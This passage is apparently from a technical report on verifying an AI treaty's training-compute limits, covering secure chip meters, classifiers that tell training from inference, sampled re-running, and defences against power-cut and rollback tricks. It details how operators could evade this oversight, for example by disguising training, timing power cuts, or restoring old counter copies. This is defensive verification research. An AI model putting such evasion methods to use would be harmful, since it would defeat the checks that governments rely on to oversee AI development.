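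A 96-bit register solves the problem. It can count to about 7.9 × 10²⁸, which would take the same chip 2.5 million years to reach. Even a chip a thousand times faster would need 2,500 years. The extra 32 bits add negligible circuitry to a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

Counting in larger units also works. If the register increases by one for every billion operations, 64 bits will last about 585,000 years. A small second register would hold the operations left over after the last full billion. A power failure would erase at most this remainder, which is less than a millionth of a second's work. Even a million power failures would erase no more than 10¹⁵ FLOP from the count. The designers must make sure that the remainder carries over from one program to the next. Otherwise an operator could split its work into pieces of just under a billion operations and keep the meter at zero.

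Larger units also make the total easier to save. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an exact count of operations rises too quickly for a chip to write every increase to flash memory, which is slow and wears out with repeated writes. A meter may also need more than one register. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), each trusted processor keeps a separate count for every chip whose results it has received, to avoid counting the same work twice.

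### Checking the meter against known work

A verifier needs to test whether a new meter design counts correctly before relying on it. Matrix multiplication makes this fairly easy, because the size of the matrices determines the correct count. Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix takes 2*mkn* FLOP. For two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, the meter should rise by 2 × 10¹², and the test would take about two milliseconds at full speed.

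Some differences between the count and the formula will be legitimate. Chips process matrices in blocks of fixed size and often fill incomplete blocks with zeros, so a matrix whose dimensions aren't multiples of the block size can require more operations than the formula predicts. The parties should agree on how to treat these cases before testing begins. The tests should cover every number format, sparse and dense matrices, and the ordinary arithmetic units as well as the tensor cores, since an operator would look for any combination the designers missed. The verifier should also run some complete training steps and compare the count with the model formula plus the expected recomputation. It could later repeat the tests on chips it picks at random.

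These tests show that the meter counts correctly while the verifier is watching. A power meter outside the chip could provide a rough check the rest of the time. The verifier would take the measured energy, subtract the energy an idle chip uses and a fixed overhead, and divide the rest by the energy needed per operation. It would find the overhead and the energy per operation by running jobs of known size.

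The published tests of this approach have been small so far. In the first, a researcher ran 21 short training jobs on a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer from Nvidia that uses at most 25 watts. The researcher calibrated the estimate on 14 jobs, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this with 200 random divisions of the jobs. The average error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the divisions the estimate for at least one job was wrong by more than 10%.

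The same researcher then ran 88 training jobs on two Nvidia V100s, an older data-centre GPU. Estimates based on power alone had a median error of 12.9%. Adding memory activity and traffic between the two GPUs raised the error to 15.1%. A small neural network that used all the measurements reduced it to 10.4%, but was also the easiest method to fool. The researcher also tried to make the estimates wrong on purpose, without using more than twice the normal GPU time. Processing much more text in each step worked best, and the worst single estimate was 41% too low. With an error that large, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would appear to be 5.9 × 10²⁵. Six-second pauses also made the monitoring program count one job as four.

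These errors may be larger in practice. The jobs trained small models on random text, each experiment used a single number format, and one person designed both the estimates and the attacks. The power readings also came from the machines' own sensors and software, not from a meter outside the chip.

A secure meter would make the power check somewhat stronger. If the meter counted each number format separately, the verifier could calculate how much energy the reported work should have used and compare that with the power record. No one can test this until a working meter exists. Even then, the conversion from energy to operations would be too uncertain to confirm a total to within a few percent. The comparison should still be able to detect a meter that has stopped counting while the chip runs at full power, or one that records only a tenth of the chip's work.

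## How can training be counted separately from other work?

A secure meter adds the same 4,096 operations for a matrix instruction whether the chip is training a model or answering a request, so a treaty that limits only training needs further evidence. There are three main ways to get it:

- Workload classification: the verifier infers what a chip is doing from measurements such as its power draw.
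- Sampled re-running: the operator declares what its chips did, and the verifier repeats random samples of the work to test the declarations.
- Compute accounting: the verifier takes the total, subtracts everything the operator can show was not training, and treats the rest as possible training.

Recent experiments have mostly concerned workload classification. The other two are still largely proposals.

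### Recognising training from measurements

A meter that counted both arithmetic operations and bytes moved to and from memory would count a good deal of inference as training. The ratio of operations to bytes can help distinguish the two, since it is far lower when a chip generates text for one user than when it multiplies large matrices. But when Rahman and Tajdari tested the ratio on an H100 with 286 set-ups that involved no training, it fell within the range for training in 101 of them, or 35%. One reason is that a language model processes all the tokens of a prompt together before it starts to write, which takes much the same large multiplications as training.

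Changes in power draw, memory use and data traffic over time reveal more, because they follow training's repeated cycle of forward pass, backward pass and parameter update. When several chips train together, they also exchange results in every cycle.

Rahman and Tajdari split their once-a-second records of nine NVML readings into 30-second windows. For each window they calculated 166 statistics, such as average power draw, how regularly it rose and fell, and how fast memory use grew. They then trained a random forest of 400 decision trees, which vote on whether a window came from AI training.

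The data came from 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that the researchers had disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. Overall, the program was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training.

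The program also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When it learned from eight of the GPU models, it classified work on the ninth with over 99% accuracy. But it needed examples from a variety of models. Versions that learned from a single consumer graphics card were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips.

All these results assume that the hardware prevents the operator from switching off or altering the readings, and from feeding fake ones to the monitoring program. Today's chips don't guarantee either protection.

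### Disguised training

In each of five rounds, the researchers also invented new ways to disguise training, then retrained the program to recognise them. Once the program had seen examples of a disguise, it recognised that disguise every time. An operator is unlikely to supply examples in advance, so the researchers also measured how well the program recognised each disguise after learning only from examples of other disguises.

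| Round | Recognised after learning from ordinary work only | Recognised after learning from other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 72–100% | 100% |
| 5, evader knows how the program works | not tested | 43–87% |

The result for several GPUs is encouraging because a run large enough to break a treaty needs many chips, which have to communicate. But the tests used at most eight GPUs in one machine, and treaty verification would involve thousands. The runs were also short, averaging under three minutes each and totaling about 65 hours. Every disguise used PyTorch, a standard software framework, so the tests did not cover an operator that writes its own low-level GPU programs. They also left out inference for many users at once, which is much of what a commercial fleet does.

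In the fifth round, the program recognised 43% of one group of disguises and 87% of the other. If it recognised only 43% of the FLOP in disguised training, an operator could do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of such training before the recognised part reached 10²⁴. Disguises also make training less efficient, and Rahman and Tajdari argue that the cost would be prohibitive for the largest runs. That cost might well deter a company, but a state that wanted a secret model might pay it.

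### When the verifier trusts neither the chip nor its host

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* assumes that the operator may have tampered with both the chip and the host computer, so the verifier ignores the chip's own readings and sends it puzzles to solve. A busy chip takes longer to solve them, so the delay gives some indication of how much other work it is doing.

The paper tests four kinds of puzzle: a search for a number whose hash meets a given condition, a long calculation whose steps the chip must do in order, a set of large matrix multiplications, and a memory test. In the memory test, the verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, asks for a calculation that uses the data. If the operator has moved the data out to make room for a model, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. In the experiments, a language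 model with 72 billion parameters needed so much memory that it pushed part of the data out, and the model was detected from the delay.

These methods can show that a chip is busy, but not that it is training a model. The competing work in the experiments was language-model inference, and the paper gives no rates of false alarms or missed cases. The first three puzzles also slow permitted work if the verifier sends them continuously. The memory test barely slows the chip, but its data takes up memory that a permitted model could have used. The design also leaves open the possibility that another GPU of the same model might solve the puzzle, which would be a serious weakness in a fleet of 100,000 identical chips. Under a treaty, these methods would most plausibly be used to check a claim that certain chips were idle.

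A 2026 workshop paper, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, tried to recognise training without using examples of other work. Its program learned only from power readings of a single GPU training models from the Llama family. Readings from training Qwen, another family of language models, were close to the Llama pattern. Readings from inference were further away, but so were readings from training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. Training BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary. A treaty that limits all training would have to count ResNet-50 and BERT too, so the method seems to recognise only one kind of training. The abstract reports no error rates.

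### A 3% error in a treaty total

Suppose the example fleet spends 29 days answering users' requests and trains nothing. Its meters record 10²⁶ FLOP. If the verifier's program labels 3.06% of this as training, the fleet will appear to have done about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, three times the draft treaty's limit.

This calculation treats the published error rate as a share of FLOP, but Rahman and Tajdari appear to have counted errors by 30-second window, so a window in which the chip sat idle counted as much as one in which it ran at full speed. Weighted by FLOP, the rate could be higher or lower, depending on which kinds of work the program misclassifies.

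False alarms would also make up a larger share of alarms in practice than in the experiment, where 62% of the runs were training. A hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP is 1% of the fleet's work over the 29 days. At the published rates, if 1% of the windows contained training, about one in four windows labelled "training" would actually contain it.

The verifier can do better by looking at each chip over the whole period. If 1,000 chips did the hidden run, the program would label them as training about 99% of the time and the other 99,000 about 3% of the time, an obvious difference. This works only if the errors are random, and they probably aren't. If the program mislabels one type of inference as training, it will keep doing so for as long as a chip does that work. The flagged chips would then include both hidden training and unusual inference, and someone would have to examine them more closely.

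Classification is therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for producing a total. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also treat it as a supplement, and consider it too coarse to check rules that forbid only some kinds of training. Scher and Thiergart expected it to be difficult against a state, though easier if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code and could collect correctly labelled examples. Rahman and Tajdari's later experiments produced better results than either judgement would have suggested, but a label still doesn't identify the model or count its FLOP.

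### Declared work and sampled re-running

The operator knows what its chips were doing. Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, it would declare each large piece of work, along with the code, data, model parameters and intermediate results. For training, the intermediate results include checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals.

The verifier would then choose random segments to check. For training, it would load one checkpoint, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether the result approximately matched the next checkpoint. For inference, it would run the declared model on saved requests and compare the answers. These checks would run in a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both parties help to secure. The verifier would control the machines so that it could trust the results, and the inspected party would control what information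 left the building so that nobody could steal its model.

Re-running a random sample of the declared work takes little computing. Suppose the operator declares 10²⁶ FLOP of inference over the 29 days, but 1% of the declared segments are false and conceal a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Each randomly chosen segment has a 99% chance of being accurately declared, so the chance of missing every false one in *n* samples is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 300 samples. If each segment is one chip working for an hour, the verifier has to re-run 300 chip-hours out of roughly 70 million.

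The other requirements are harder to meet. Running the same calculation twice on a GPU does not always give exactly the same answer, so the parties need to agree on how much difference is acceptable. The operator has to keep users' requests until the verifier has drawn its samples, which raises privacy problems. It must also commit to its records, for example by handing over a hash of each segment, before it learns which segments the verifier will choose.

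An operator might also be able to forge a record that passes this test. Re-running shows that the declared code and data produce the declared result, but Baker and colleagues say the verifier also needs evidence that the operator could not have produced the record without doing the declared work. They suggest further constraints but say it is unclear which would be enough. A secure meter could help by limiting how much computing the operator had available to forge a record.

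Sampling also relies on the hidden work filling whole segments. If the operator instead overstated the arithmetic in every segment by 1%, re-running the segments would still reproduce every answer, but the same 10²⁴ FLOP would be missing. To catch this, the verifier would have to measure the operations in each re-run segment with an error below 1%. Chips with secure meters in the trusted cluster would make that possible.

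### Certificates signed by the chip

Baker and colleagues also propose having chips issue workload certificates, which are signed records of how a chip produced a result. A certificate could show, for example, that a particular model came from particular code and data, or that a particular model generated a particular answer. The proposal depends on secure boot, which stops a chip from starting with system software that lacks an approved signature.

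When loading a job, the operator would declare whether it was training or inference and where in memory the model and data were located. The system software would check the declaration against the code and what happened as the job ran. During training, for instance, the chips repeatedly combine their results to update the parameters, so the declared parameters should be part of that exchange. If the declaration matched, the chip would sign a certificate. Alternatively, it could sign a log for the verifier to examine later in a protected environment.

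The software has to follow what happens inside the cluster. Inspecting the files that leave the data centre isn't enough, because an operator could encode a trained model inside output that looks harmless. Baker and colleagues consider it difficult to recognise parameters and data that an operator has deliberately obscured. They cite a limited open-source version of workload certificates, but comprehensive certificates exist only as an outline.

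Baker and colleagues suggest labeling each certificate with the amount of computing its job used, for example in GPU-hours. If the chip had a secure meter, the chip's software could instead record the meter's count at the start and end of the job. The verifier could then add up the amounts on the training certificates, provided it could also detect any certificates the operator had withheld.

### Subtracting what the operator can prove

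Re-running and certificates both establish what the declared work was, but not whether the operator declared everything. Scher and Thiergart describe how compute accounting could help check this. A data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

Chip-hours leave a lot of room. Over 29 days the example fleet could do 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at peak speed. If the operator proves that it did 10²⁶ FLOP of inference, the other 1.5 × 10²⁶ might be time the chips spent waiting for data, or it might be hidden training. With secure meters, the verifier can start from the work the chips actually did:

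| Entry | FLOP over 29 days |
|---|---|
| Metered total | 1.000 × 10²⁶ |
| Verified inference | 0.960 × 10²⁶ |
| Approved training, each run below the limit | 0.020 × 10²⁶ |
| Verified simulations and other non-AI work | 0.017 × 10²⁶ |
| Unexplained | 0.003 × 10²⁶ |

The unexplained work is 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is too little for a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. But if the inference figure could be 1% too high, another 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP could have gone to hidden training. The maximum would then be about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the accounts would no longer rule out a violation. In either case, they would not rule out forbidden post-training, because the draft treaty's ban on that begins at 10²³ FLOP.

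Longer periods also require greater accuracy, because an operator could spread a hidden run over many months. The fleet performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, and 10²⁴ FLOP is only 0.08% of that. The verifier could still sample finely enough, since about 3,800 clean samples would show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.08% of the segments were false. The parties are much less likely to be able to agree on the arithmetic in each segment to that precision.

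Baker and colleagues designed their methods for larger violations, defining large-scale AI work as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. Even 2,000 of the example fleet's chips, running for two months at 40% utilisation, would do about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the draft treaty's limit. Baker and colleagues expect methods that infer a chip's work from outside measurements to suit only agreements that can tolerate a fairly large margin of error. A meter in the chip would remove the error from the total, but not from the entries that the verifier subtracts.

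Some of these entries are easy to check. Anyone can confirm the results of cryptocurrency mining almost instantly without repeating the work. A very large simulation is harder to check, and Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether the claim makes sense for the organisation. For example, they would be suspicious of an AI company that claimed to have spent a billion dollars on computing for weather forecasts.

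A treaty might also be able to exempt some chips from most of the accounting if they are made unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code.

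The accounting this saves depends on the threshold. At 40% utilisation, 128 of the example fleet's chips need about 226 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than six years to reach 10²⁵. But they need only 23 days to reach 10²³, so one isolated group could break the draft treaty's limit on post-training within a month. The verifier would still have to check such groups' work, though much less often.

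### Which activities count as training?

Even if the parties knew exactly what every chip did, they could disagree about which work counts toward the total. The treaty needs to define what counts, and the meter's records should be detailed enough to apply those definitions.

The most important case is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. On the chip, generating an answer is inference. It takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on the answer takes another six. If the developer trains on every answer, generation accounts for a quarter of these operations. If the developer keeps only one answer in four, generation accounts for 57%.

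A treaty that counted only parameter updates would miss the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning, and a developer could reduce its recorded total further by generating more answers and discarding most of them. The sensible rule is to count the generation, but this is difficult if the answers come from separate chips that appear to be running an ordinary inference service. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their workloads, so it isn't clear how their program would label it.

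Synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for another to learn from, raises the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes 1.5 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model with 20 billion parameters then trains on them, using 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The smaller model's training is well within the draft treaty's limit, but the total is over it if the treaty also counts the compute used to write the data.

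Text generated for users may also become training data later. An operator could answer users' requests for a year and then train a model on the saved answers, after the verifier had already subtracted that compute as inference. One solution is to require the operator to declare where its training data came from, and to move the compute used to generate any text its own models wrote from the inference entry to the training entry. This would still miss the compute used to produce data that the operator bought or downloaded, unless the treaty assigned a standard amount to it.

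In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher usually has to process every token the student learns from, so its forward passes are part of the training and fairly easy to count. It is harder to decide whether to count any of the teacher's own training. Counting all of it for Llama 3.1 405B would add 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, making any student of that model illegal, however small. Leaving it out lets a developer transfer many of the teacher's abilities with a fraction of the original compute. A treaty could address this by setting a lower limit for distillation, as the draft does for further training of existing models.

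Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of data, is training by any reasonable definition. Rahman and Tajdari labelled it that way, including 42 runs of a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. Its compute is harder to add up. A round of 9 × 10²² FLOP falls just below the draft treaty's limit for post-training. If an operator applies twenty such rounds to the same model in sequence, the model receives 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 18 times the limit. If twenty customers each fine-tune their own copy with one round, every copy stays below the limit. Certificates would therefore have to identify the model each round started from.

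Leaving out failed experiments, as Erben and colleagues do, is reasonable when estimating what went into a finished model, but it would be risky in a treaty because the operator decides what counts as a failure. It could train a model past the limit, declare the run a failure and keep the parameters. The limit should therefore apply to each run as it happens, whatever the result. A run that resumes from saved parameters should add to the earlier total, and one that starts again from random parameters should begin at zero. An operator could then do fifty separate experiments of 5 × 10²² FLOP, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ in all, without breaking the limit. If the parties want to prevent that, they will need a separate cap on each operator's total training.

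## How does the meter keep its total through resets and power cuts?

A chip's fast registers lose their contents when the power goes off. If the meter kept its count only there, an operator could train for 29 days, switch the example fleet off for a minute, and present the verifier with 100,000 meters that all read zero. A secure meter therefore needs non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, and a way to stop the operator from restoring an older value.

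A reset that leaves the power on is easier to handle than a power cut. When software restarts an accelerator after an error, the restart normally clears the chip's registers. Designers can avoid connecting the meter to the wire that carries the reset signal, so the meter keeps counting.

### What the meter has to remember

| Item | What it records | How it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime count | All the work metered since manufacture, separately for each number format | Only upwards |
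| Session count | The work metered since the current session began | Returns to zero when an authorised session begins |
| Report sequence number | How many signed reports the meter has issued | Up by one with each report |
| Reset record | The lifetime count at the start of each session, and who approved it | New entries only |

A session is a period that the parties want to account for separately, such as one approved training run. It has to continue through a power cut, or the operator could end it at will by switching off the power.

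The meter needs both a lifetime count and a session count. Suppose a chip serves requests for two years at 40% utilisation and then joins the 29-day run. Its lifetime count rises from about 2.5 × 10²² to 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, and the verifier can't work out the size of the run from the final figure alone. The session count starts at zero and finishes at 10²¹ FLOP, the chip's share of the run. But if the verifier saw only session counts, the operator could split a forbidden run across several sessions and report just one. The verifier can detect this by checking that the reported session totals add up to the lifetime count. Each session must begin the moment the previous one ends, so that all work is counted in a session.

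The meter can produce a session count without a second counter. It saves the lifetime count when the session starts and later subtracts the saved count from the current one. A reset therefore adds an entry to the record without erasing anything.

### Ways to save the count

O'Gara and colleagues outline several storage designs but give no figures for their limits. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) offers a rough comparison, with figures for Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), the security chips in many computers. TPMs contain monotonic counters, which can only go up, and they keep their value without power. These counters can increase about ten times a second and wear out after 300,000 to 1.4 million writes. The flash memory in a purpose-built meter might perform better or worse.

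The most direct design writes every increase in the total to flash memory. Even if the meter counted in units of a billion operations, the total would rise a million times a second at peak speed. That is 100,000 times faster than a TPM counter can handle, and memory with the same endurance as the TPM's would wear out in 0.3 to 1.4 seconds.

Another design keeps the count in SRAM, a fast memory that needs constant power, and adds a capacitor, which stores electric charge. When the supply begins to fail, the capacitor keeps the storage circuit running long enough to copy the count to flash. This preserves the exact count and wears the flash very little, since a chip that lost power ten times a day would take 82 years to make 300,000 writes. But capacitors age, and an operator would have a reason to make this one fail. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that an operator could time a power cut to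 interrupt a write. The meter can guard against this by keeping two copies and always overwriting the older one, so one complete copy survives.

A meter could also copy the count at regular intervals, such as once an hour. This works without a capacitor, but a power cut erases whatever the meter counted since the last copy. To compensate, the meter could add a fixed amount to its count each time it starts. O'Gara and colleagues consider a design without a capacitor unsuitable for an exact count of operations, but a treaty may not need an exact count as long as the recorded total is never too low.

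Fuses don't need rewriting. The chip permanently burns one for each increment, so the count can't fall, but the number of fuses limits how high it can go. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calculates that about 2,000 antifuses (links that a high voltage permanently closes) could record one licence a day for five years. If a chip ran at peak speed for those five years, each of 2,000 fuses would have to represent about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 22 hours of work. Across the example fleet, one fuse per chip would represent 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times the draft treaty's limit. Existing chips probably have fewer fuses available; Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, guesses that they have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. Fuses therefore suit rare events, such as the start of a session, better than a running total. Burning an antifuse also requires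 a high-voltage supply outside the meter's circuit, which an attacker might disable, so the meter should confirm each burn before it allows more work.

### How much work a power cut could hide

A chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second can perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. If the meter copies its count hourly and has no capacitor, a power cut just before the copy erases that hour's count. Across 100,000 chips, the loss could reach 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than three times the draft treaty's limit on post-training.

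An operator could repeatedly save the model's parameters after 59 minutes, cut the power, restart and resume training, and the meters would never record anything. At 40% utilisation, about eight such cuts would hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Copying more often reduces the loss but wears the memory out sooner:

| Interval between copies | Most work lost per chip (FLOP) | Most work lost across the fleet (FLOP) | Writes in five years | Time to reach 300,000 writes |
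|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10²³ | 44,000 | 34 years |
| 10 minutes | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²² | 263,000 | 5.7 years |
| 1 minute | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 million | 7 months |
| 1 second | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁰ | 158 million | 3.5 days |

O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip stays in service for around three years. At the lower endurance figure, the memory would last that long if the meter copied its total every hour, or even every ten minutes. Copying it every minute would wear out a single place in memory in seven months, but using ten places in turn would extend that to nearly six years.

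Shorter intervals make the trick much less attractive, because an operator who had to reload a large model every minute would have little time left for training. Some incentive remains, since each power cut still leaves some work uncounted.

### Charging for each restart

The meter can remove that incentive by adding a full interval's work to its saved count whenever it starts. The chip can't have done more than that since the last save, so the new count is never below the true total. If the meter saves every hour, an operator who cuts the power 59 minutes after a save still has a full hour's work added to the count.

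The meter must save the increased count to flash before the accelerator does any work. If it held the new count only in SRAM, the operator could run the accelerator for 59 minutes and cut the power again, and flash would still hold the old count. The meter would then add only one interval for two intervals of work.

The interval between saves should also be measured in operations rather than time. Chips work faster in some number formats than in others, and an operator might be able to slow the clock that times the saves. Saving the count after every 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations avoids both problems, and it means an idle chip causes no wear.

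After a restart, the meter counts work that an honest operator's chips never did. With hourly copies, one restart of the whole fleet adds 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP to the total. At 40% utilisation, a power cut at a random moment loses on average only about 0.7 × 10²³ FLOP of real work, so the other 2.9 × 10²³ is an overcount. Four such restarts would overcount by almost 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than a forbidden training run. If the meter instead saves a copy after a fixed number of operations, the average overcount falls to half the interval between copies, or 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP per restart. Shortening that interval to 6 × 10¹⁷ operations cuts the overcount to 3 × 10²² FLOP.

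The meter should list these charges separately from the work it has counted. It has no record of which number format the lost work used, and the verifier will want to see how much of the total is an estimate. The parties could agree to waive some charges, but each waiver risks letting the operator do uncounted work.

A capacitor would make most of these additions to the count unnecessary. O'Gara and colleagues suggest combining one with hourly copies. The capacitor's final save could include a marker showing that the shutdown was clean. If the meter finds the marker at the next start, it resumes from the exact count. If the marker is missing, it adds the full interval. An honest operator would then have the full interval added only when the capacitor fails. Sabotaging the capacitor would not help an operator hide computation, because the meter would add the full interval.

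Petrie's two designs don't need a saved total because the chip requires a licence to run. In the off-switch design, the chip's allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on. The allowance rises when the chip receives a valid licence and falls with each operation, and the chip stops when the allowance reaches zero. The authority that issues the licences can keep the total, because the chip can't have done more work than the licences allowed.

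The operator still loses any unused allowance in a power cut. The example licence in Petrie's 2024 design covers 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or about six and a half days at 1.8 billion cycles per second. An operator who lost power just after loading it would forfeit up to 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than half of one chip's work in the 29-day run. Smaller licences would waste less but require more frequent contact with the authority. They would also let the authority switch the chips off, which some states would find harder to accept than a meter.

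### Preventing the return of an old count

A signature on the saved count doesn't prevent rollback. The operator could copy the flash memory on day 5, let the chip work until day 29, and then write the old copy back. The chip's signature on that copy would still be valid. Petrie warns of the same attack on a chip's record of used licences.

The usual defence pairs the saved record with a small monotonic counter in protected memory. Whenever the meter saves a record, it raises the counter by one and puts the new number in the record. If the record in flash later has a lower number than the counter, it is probably an old copy. Only the counter needs special protection, so the record can stay in ordinary flash.

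TPMs already contain suitable counters. According to *NV Indexes*, a TPM counter is a 64-bit number that can only increase. An attacker can't return the count to zero by deleting the counter and creating a new one, because the TPM starts any new counter at the highest value that any of its counters has reached. Intel's hardware counters, by contrast, could be reset to zero, but *SvTPM* (2019) explains that this required destroying the counter and creating another with a new identifier, so anyone who knew the old identifier could detect the change.

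These counters are too slow to count FLOP but fast enough to give each hourly save a number. The TPM code in Android's public repository includes an error for memory that is temporarily unavailable because of a limit on how often software may write to it. A secure meter would have to stop the accelerator when this error occurs, or the operator could trigger the limit on purpose and run uncounted computation.

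Another precedent is the replay-protected memory block, a reserved area of the eMMC flash storage in many phones. The storage accepts a write only if it comes with an authentication code, which can't be computed without a secret key. Prado explains in *RPMB, a secret place inside the eMMC* that this code covers the data and the current value of a write counter, so an old write command won't work a second time. The counter has 32 bits, never resets, and stops at about 4.3 billion. A meter that saved its count every second would take 136 years to reach that limit, though the flash might wear out first.

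*CRISP* (2024), a design for protecting stored data in cloud computing, uses this kind of memory because it is faster and lasts much longer than the counters in TPMs. The key is 256 bits long, according to the chip maker NXP, and setting it is irreversible, according to the documentation for a software library on pkg.go.dev. SD cards offer the same function, and the SD Association expects manufacturers to use it mainly in products that pair a particular card with a particular host. That would suit a meter, whose storage should work with only one chip.

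Replay-protected memory guarantees only that its own counter will not go down. A developer on the Linux kernel mailing list describes an attack on phones in which a robot enters PIN codes while a probe cuts the write signal to the flash after each guess, so the count of failed attempts never rises. Replay-protected memory can help, because the phone can refuse another attempt until the memory's counter has gone up. But the phone's software has to enforce that rule, so an attacker who can replace the software can remove it.

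A meter has the same weakness, so its circuits must block further work until each save succeeds, and the chip must reject unapproved firmware, including old versions with known flaws. Nvidia's documentation, which Petrie quotes, lists this kind of firmware protection among the H100's features. That implies the chip already has some protected memory, although Petrie could not establish how much of it is free.

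*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) points out a further problem with pairing a record with a counter: a machine may crash after raising the counter but before saving the new record. At the next start the record is one number behind, exactly as if someone had restored an old copy. Treating every such case as cheating would mean accusing honest operators whose power failed between the two steps.

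The meter can get around this by adding to its total when it restarts. If the record is one number behind, the meter can accept it and add two intervals of work, the most an operator could have hidden by restoring the previous copy. If the record is further behind, a single crash can't have caused the gap, and the chip should stay off until inspectors have examined the chip.

### Who may start a new session

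No one, including the chip maker and the treaty's officials, should be able to lower the lifetime count. If a fault makes a meter count too much, the parties can sign a correction and store it beside the original figure.

Under a treaty, suitable times to start a new session would be licence renewal, the start of an approved training run and the end of a reporting period. The order to start a session should name the chip, so that the operator can't use one order on all 100,000 chips. It should also give the new session's number, so that the operator can't reuse the same order every day.

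Several proposals would require more than one authority to sign firmware updates. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose a chip that accepts new firmware only if a set number of authorised parties have signed it. The chip would stop working if it went too long without an update, perhaps three months. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that different kinds of update could need approval from different parties.

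Changing the firmware could change how the meter counts, so in a treaty between two rivals, both governments should have to sign any update. Starting a new session erases nothing, so the operator and the verifier could reasonably do it without the other government. If an authority refused to sign or lost its connection, the old session would continue and the meter would keep counting, so neither side could use the procedure to shut down the other's chips.

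### Repair, replacement and retirement

A monotonic counter normally belongs to one machine. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* notes that trusted hardware should prevent anyone from stopping a program on one server and restarting it on another with the same counter. A lifetime count should likewise stay with its chip. A replacement chip would start with its own key and count, and the verifier would keep the old chip's final reading in the accounts.

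A chip that fails completely can't provide a final reading, so the verifier must assume it ran at peak speed from its last reading until inspectors confirmed the failure. If 1,000 of the fleet's chips fail 30 days after their last readings, this assumed compute could total 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well over the draft treaty's limit. If chips were read daily and inspectors confirmed each failure within a day, the verifier would have to assume at most two days of work per chip, or 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP for all 1,000.

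Repairs could erase the total if the meter and the accelerator are separate parts, because an operator could claim that the meter had broken and fit a new one that read zero. Designers could borrow the TPM's rule and start the new meter at the old one's final count, or at a higher estimate if the old meter was unreadable. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest pairing components, so that parts check one another's identifiers and work only in approved combinations. Both parties would have to approve any new pairing. Inspectors might also have to attend repairs, because a sealed enclosure that keeps the operator away from the meter would also obstruct ordinary maintenance.

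Treaty proposals have focused more on new chips than on retired ones. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime that tracks each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, and by default bars transfers to unmonitored sites. The same tracking could cover the end of a chip's life. The operator would provide a final reading and then destroy the chip in front of inspectors. The verifier would treat any later reading signed with that chip's key as evidence of a violation.

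An operator may prefer to keep old chips as spares. Koopmanschap and Barten's regime includes continuous checks that powered-off hardware stays off. The meter could support these checks, because a stored chip should return to service with the same lifetime count it had when it left. A missing chip is more serious, since no one can read its meter. A chip with only a meter would keep running, but under Petrie's licensing scheme the authority could stop issuing licences for it, and it would stop working when its allowance ran out.

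### Start-up, counting, saving and recovery

The meter described here combines parts that already exist in other products with rules that no one has tested together. It would work as follows:

1. When the power comes on, the chip checks its firmware and reads the latest complete record and the monotonic counter.
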